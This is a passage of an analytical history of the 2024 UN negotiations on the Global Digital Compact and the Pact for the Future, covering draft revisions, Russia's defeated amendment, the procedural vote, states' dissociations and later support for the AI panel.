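The Compact's facilitators put Rev.3 under a silence procedure that ran until 3 p.m. on 16 July. According to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that broke silence. Since both rich and poor countries objected, the draft cannot have fully satisfied either group.

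Outsiders had difficulty following what happened next. In the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), issued three days after the deadline, campaign groups complained that Rev.3, unlike earlier versions, was not public. It became known through a leak. *Error 404* also reports that the facilitators gave no timetable for further talks and shut non-governmental groups out of the formal process. However, *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), from DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, mentions a consultation for such groups scheduled for 22 August.

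Rev.4 of the Compact circulated from the last week of August, with a deadline of 3 p.m. on the 29th. DENIC reports that states broke silence again, although the text differed only slightly from Rev.3. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that studies the internet, compared the two versions and found that the changes did the most harm to the wording on follow-up to earlier UN summits on the information society. The statement that internet governance "must remain" global became a statement that it would "continue to be" global. Fiona Alexander, an internet policy specialist whose first impressions appear in a mailing-list message from Paul (2024), noted that the AI panel and the annual dialogue were still in the text. By then the two AI bodies were probably not the main obstacle, though the evidence is incomplete because the objections were confidential.

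This timing explains why Rev.3 of the Pact, sent to states on 27 August, still had its reference to the Compact in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. The Compact's Rev.3 had failed in July, and its Rev.4 was about to fail. In September, IISD still wrote that states would annex the Compact "if agreed". The Pact's facilitators could not remove the brackets without assuming the result of a negotiation they did not run.

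The final changes seem to have been small. In a mailing-list exchange with Gatto (2024), a colleague refers to a 6 September version that differed little from the August text. The facilitators published their final version shortly before the Summit. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, reports in *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) that more than ten states broke silence on the Compact over the whole process.

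Reactions to the final Compact depended on what people had hoped for. Wainaina and Marani (2024), in *A New Era in Digital Governance*, described it as a significant step forward. They had asked governments in April to close the digital divide and fill gaps in AI governance. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, Alison Gillwald, director of the think tank Research ICT Africa, saw a "significant erosion of principles of equity" and of commitments to international solidarity. The drafts support both judgements, because the Compact created the first AI bodies in which every UN member has a say, but during the negotiations it lost the fund that might have helped poorer members use them.

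### The panel and the dialogue after adoption

The Compact left the size, membership and working methods of both bodies to a further negotiation. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, a zero draft on 19 March and five readings of it by 12 May. Military AI remained outside the scope of both bodies. In the second revision, in early June, the UN (2025) recalled that the Compact applied to the non-military domain, and in the third, the UN (2025) stated outright that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, which provides for a panel of 40 members. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and the resolution scheduled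 the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

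## The last weeks and Russia's failed amendment

In the 26 days before the Summit, the facilitators looked for a version of the Pact that no government would formally oppose, but they did not find one. The General Assembly adopted the Pact anyway, after 143 states voted not to consider an amendment from Russia and five other countries.

### Objections to the last three drafts

IISD reported that on 5 September, two days after the deadline for Rev.3, UN officials told civil society groups that states had broken silence on the draft. The report does not name the objectors. States had also objected to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration on Future Generations in August, and its facilitators acknowledged on 9 September that several still lacked consensus. Dennis Francis, the outgoing President of the General Assembly, left the declaration's final wording to his successor, Yang, because the talks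 on the Pact might affect it.

The Pact's facilitators issued Rev.4 on 13 September, calling it their "best possible effort to bridge the different views". IISD's *Updated Programme for the Summit of the Future Available*, which quotes their letter, appeared before anyone had announced whether the draft still stood after its 16 September deadline. It probably did not, because a fifth revision followed within days.

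The next objections came on the evening of Thursday 19 September, three days before the Summit. Lynch (2024), in *UNGA 79 special edition*, reports that Russia sent a letter opposing more than 25 provisions, including calls for restraint in the use of nuclear weapons and of AI in conflict. Belarus, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela joined Russia in opposing language on human rights, gender equality and partnerships with civil society. Saudi Arabia objected to a passage on fossil fuels. Pakistan wrote on behalf of its like-minded group, by then 16 countries, to oppose five provisions, including the passage on global shocks, which the facilitators had already weakened. Lynch puts support for the draft at 175 states.

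According to Global Policy UN Watch, the group objected to Rev.5 over debt, climate finance and "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, rich countries have greater duties than poor ones because they have done more damage to the environment and have more money and technology to repair it. Many developed countries wanted to confine the principle to climate action, while Pakistan's group wanted it to cover all sustainable development.

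Yang took over the search for a compromise and gave the group much of what it wanted on this point. In October its members thanked him for applying the principle to "the entirety of sustainable development" in paragraph 20, but at the same meeting the European Union described the principle as confined to "the strict context of climate action". The concession may explain why most of Pakistan's group did not side with Russia on 22 September, though none of its members gave that reason.

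### Disputes outside technology

The five recognised nuclear powers negotiated the passage on nuclear disarmament with a coalition that includes Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Adopt UN ‘Pact for the Future’*. Late changes weakened it. Under Rev.4, states would have recommended that the General Assembly "start preparation" of a special session on disarmament. The tabled text recommends only work that "could support preparation" of one, as Pearls and Irritations' *The United Nations pact for the future* notes.

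Governments disagreed over whether to treat climate change as a threat to peace. A group of 66 countries wanted UN bodies, including the Security Council, to address the link. According to *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* (Farand, 2024), Russia, Turkey, Brazil and India were opposed. They argued that treating climate change as a security matter could justify interference in countries' affairs. The facilitators weakened the language over successive drafts, and the peace and security chapter no longer mentions climate change. Switzerland later complained that the vast majority of states had accepted an Action on the subject in the last silence procedure.

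Rev.3 introduced a promise to "transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which campaigners welcomed in the Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Latest UN Pact commits to ‘transition away from fossil fuels’* (2024). Saudi Arabia fought such language throughout the talks, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN*, but the promise stayed in the text.

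Delegations could not bargain over Security Council reform in these weeks because they had agreed to treat the separately negotiated text as "closed". The co-chairs of those negotiations restated this understanding in a letter of 23 August, published by the United Nations (2024). India still thought the result fell short, since it wanted a fixed timetable for negotiating a text and more seats, both permanent and elected.

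On finance, states disagreed mainly about who should be in charge. The tabled text invites the International Monetary Fund to review how the world handles government debt. Pakistan's group wanted the UN to have the central role, while the United States considered the subject outside the UN's mandate. On human rights, Russia and several allies opposed new work and funding for the UN's human rights office, which the European Union and Australia wanted to strengthen.

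### The amendment and the Charter

The United Nations' *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), numbered A/79/L.3, lists six sponsors: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. It would have added one paragraph after paragraph 17, at the end of the chapeau. In it, states would have reaffirmed that intergovernmental decisions drive the UN, and that the UN "and its system" shall not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. They would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether UN bodies respected this duty and whether they duplicated one another's work, "in particular" because of the Pact. He would have had to present proposals for avoiding duplication at the Assembly's next session.

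For the rule on domestic matters, the sponsors cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which has three parts:

- Nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.
- Nothing in the Charter requires members to submit such matters to settlement under it.
- The principle does not limit enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force.

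The amendment restated only the first part of Article 2(7), leaving out the exception for enforcement. This omission would have had little legal effect, because the paragraph referred to the article and an Assembly resolution cannot change the Charter. The evaluation was the more substantive addition, since the Charter does not require the Secretary-General to check whether UN agencies are interfering in domestic affairs. Governments could have used such a review to challenge human rights monitoring or aid programmes they disliked.

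Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, objected that the Pact did not mention non-intervention, which he called a fundamental principle of international law. This complaint had support well beyond the six sponsors. In October, Pakistan's group regretted that the Pact omitted non-interference, sovereign equality and the right of peoples under occupation to self-determination.

Russia's proposed paragraph largely repeated the Charter, and its opponents did not criticise its wording in the debate, so any claim that they objected to its content is an inference. Mexico's delegate said that nobody had raised the text during the negotiations, so delegations had been unable to consider it properly. Venezuela's delegate replied that its substance had been raised and ignored. Mexico also said it would have liked to propose amendments of its own. Accepting Russia's could have encouraged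 other governments to reopen their own disputes an hour before leaders were due to speak.

Some reports exaggerated the amendment's likely effect. ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'* describes amendments that would have "significantly watered down the pact", but Russia's single paragraph would have left all 56 Actions in place. It would have changed no provision on AI or autonomous weapons, although Russia had objected to the language on AI in conflict three days earlier. At most, the review of duplication could have covered the new AI panel and dialogue, since the Compact is an annex to the Pact.

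### The morning of 22 September

The outcome was uncertain enough that Guterres had prepared three speeches, for approval, rejection or an unclear result, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Common Dreams (2024). The United Nations' official record, *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), shows that Yang opened the session at 9.25 a.m. and called on Vershinin first.

Vershinin asked the Assembly to postpone adoption and continue negotiating. He said that if it refused, Russia and its partners would propose their amendment, and that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the Pact and the Compact.

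The delegate of the Republic of the Congo then spoke for the African Group, which his country was chairing. He said that the amendment would not help African states achieve their hopes, and proposed that the Assembly take no decision on it. Yang treated this as a motion under rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allows a delegate to move to adjourn debate on an item. Two speakers may support the motion and two may oppose it, and then the Assembly must vote on it immediately. If the motion concerns a proposal and passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on it.

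Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour of the motion. Venezuela, also speaking for Iran and Syria, called it a manoeuvre that showed the arrogance of certain Western states. Belarus asked members to consider the amendment on its merits. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

| Vote on the motion | States |
|---|---|
| In favour (143) | Include Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa, the United States and all EU members |
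| Against (7) | Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria |
| Abstaining (15) | Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
| No recorded vote (28) | Include Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Mali, Niger and Venezuela |

Sudan was the only country to vote against the African Group's motion without having sponsored the amendment. Pakistan's group split, with seven members abstaining, four voting against, three in favour and two not recorded as voting. Of Africa's 54 countries, 42 supported the motion. ABC News presents this support as notable because Russia has gained influence in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and the Central African Republic. None of those four countries voted for the motion or joined Russia in voting against it.

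After a Secretariat official read out a statement on costs, Yang asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. Nobody objected. Any member, including Russia, could have requested a recorded vote. Russia's UN mission later stressed that it "did not block the adoption". Russia may have wanted to avoid another defeat on that scale, though its diplomats did not give this as a reason.

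Several accounts confuse these steps. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) states that 143 countries voted against the amendment and lists Venezuela as a sponsor. The subheading of TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia’s objection* suggests that seven states voted against the Pact, although the article describes the vote more accurately. The Assembly voted only on the motion. "Congo" in the record means the Republic of the Congo (Brazzaville); the Democratic Republic of the Congo is listed separately among the votes in favour.

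### Whether states had agreed the text in advance

Russia based its procedural complaint on the fourth paragraph of resolution 76/307, under which states were to agree the Pact "in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". Vershinin said this had not happened and there was therefore "nothing to adopt". He blamed the people who had run the talks before Yang, and claimed that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the text by section and paragraph.

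That last claim is hard to reconcile with the second reading, in which delegations spent weeks going through the zero draft paragraph by paragraph. Russia made a more careful version of the claim on 7 October, when the Assembly met to hear states' views on the Pact. According to the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024), the Russian delegate said that the format had let countries state their positions to the facilitators and the room, but not work out wording with one another. Pakistan's group, which had asked for line-by-line negotiation, made a similar point and did not want the facilitators' method to become a precedent.

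South Africa defended the process as "intensive and transparent" and said everyone had had a chance to express their views. It praised the facilitators for rising above "lowest-common-denominator politics". Gertze, by then speaking only for Namibia, thanked delegations for their flexibility but regretted that they had not reached full consensus on "some highly sensitive issues".

Russia had a point about the rule, because states were still objecting on 19 September and Yang tabled the text the next day without claiming that they had stopped. Venezuela asked the UN's lawyers to explain what "agreed in advance" meant, but Yang moved to the vote without calling on the lawyers. The lapse did not invalidate the Pact, however, because the Assembly can depart from a procedure it set for itself, and no state objected when Yang asked for adoption.

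Line-by-line negotiation under a consensus rule would have given each of the 193 delegations many more opportunities to hold up the text, and the facilitators already had only days between their last drafts. It might have given countries a stronger sense of ownership, but it probably would not have reconciled Russia's demands with those of the states that wanted more on human rights.

### Dissociation and what it changes

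A state dissociates itself when it lets the Assembly adopt a text but declares that it does not support all or part of it. Argentina went furthest, rejecting the Pact and both annexes. It cited President Javier Milei's commitment to "the ideas of freedom" but did not identify any paragraph it objected to. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact but accepted the Declaration on Future Generations. Other states rejected particular provisions, although Iran and Hungary did so without using the word "dissociate".

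| State | What it rejected |
|---|---|
| Argentina | The Pact and both annexes |
| Russia | The consensus on the Pact and Compact, especially on disarmament, human rights funding and the role of NGOs |
| Iran | Anything contrary to its laws and values, the Action on nuclear disarmament and ten provisions of the Compact |
| Nicaragua | Any implementation that would violate its sovereignty or laws |
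| Venezuela | Provisions without consensus that conflict with its policies, including paragraphs 38 and 74(a) |
| Syria | Three provisions on the UN human rights office and the Commission on the Status of Women |
| Türkiye | References to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
| Hungary | Passages on migration |
| Israel | Language on "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that states impose on their own |

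Iran's ten provisions do not include the one creating the AI panel and dialogue, although Iran insisted that any such body respect national sovereignty. Russia objected to what it saw as an attempt to give NGOs the same status as states in decisions about technology.

The Pact was never legally binding, so a state's dissociation from it does not change its legal force. Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that Vershinin said at the Summit that provisions without consensus did not "impose any obligations" on Russia. The United States supported the Pact but told the Assembly that it created no rights or obligations under international law.

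Dissociating from a provision helps a state in later negotiations. Diplomats often defend a disputed phrase by pointing out that every state has accepted it before, and a state that dissociated itself can reply that it did not. Russia stated this purpose when it said that the provisions it opposed must not pass automatically into other UN documents or guide the Secretariat's work.

A government can protect its position in this way without dissociating from the text. Austria joined the consensus but declared that the disarmament passages were not agreed language for future talks. It also said it understood the Assembly's own work on autonomous weapons to complement that of the Geneva expert group, which helped keep open the option of addressing these weapons in New York.

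Dissociation also does not stop the work that the Pact calls for. The Secretariat estimated that one set of requests in the Pact would cost an extra $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025, before staff assessment, an internal UN tax on salaries. If the Assembly approves such spending, Russia and Argentina must pay their share like every other member.

### Support since 2024 and the review

The largest change since then has been in US policy. In October 2024 the American delegate said the United States was "proud to support the Pact", while opposing a new UN office on AI. After President Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, his administration rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, which the Pact's first chapter aims to advance. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council the United States rejected attempts by international bodies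 to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the AI panel promised in the Compact.

China has more reason to defend the package. Although it abstained on the African Group's motion, it told the Assembly in October 2024 that the UN should lead on governing AI and that no "small circle" of countries should monopolise the subject.

States can ignore the Pact without withdrawing from it, so the leaders' review in September 2028 will be the main formal test of whether governments still support it. The Trump administration is due to represent the United States at the review, since Trump's term runs until January 2029.
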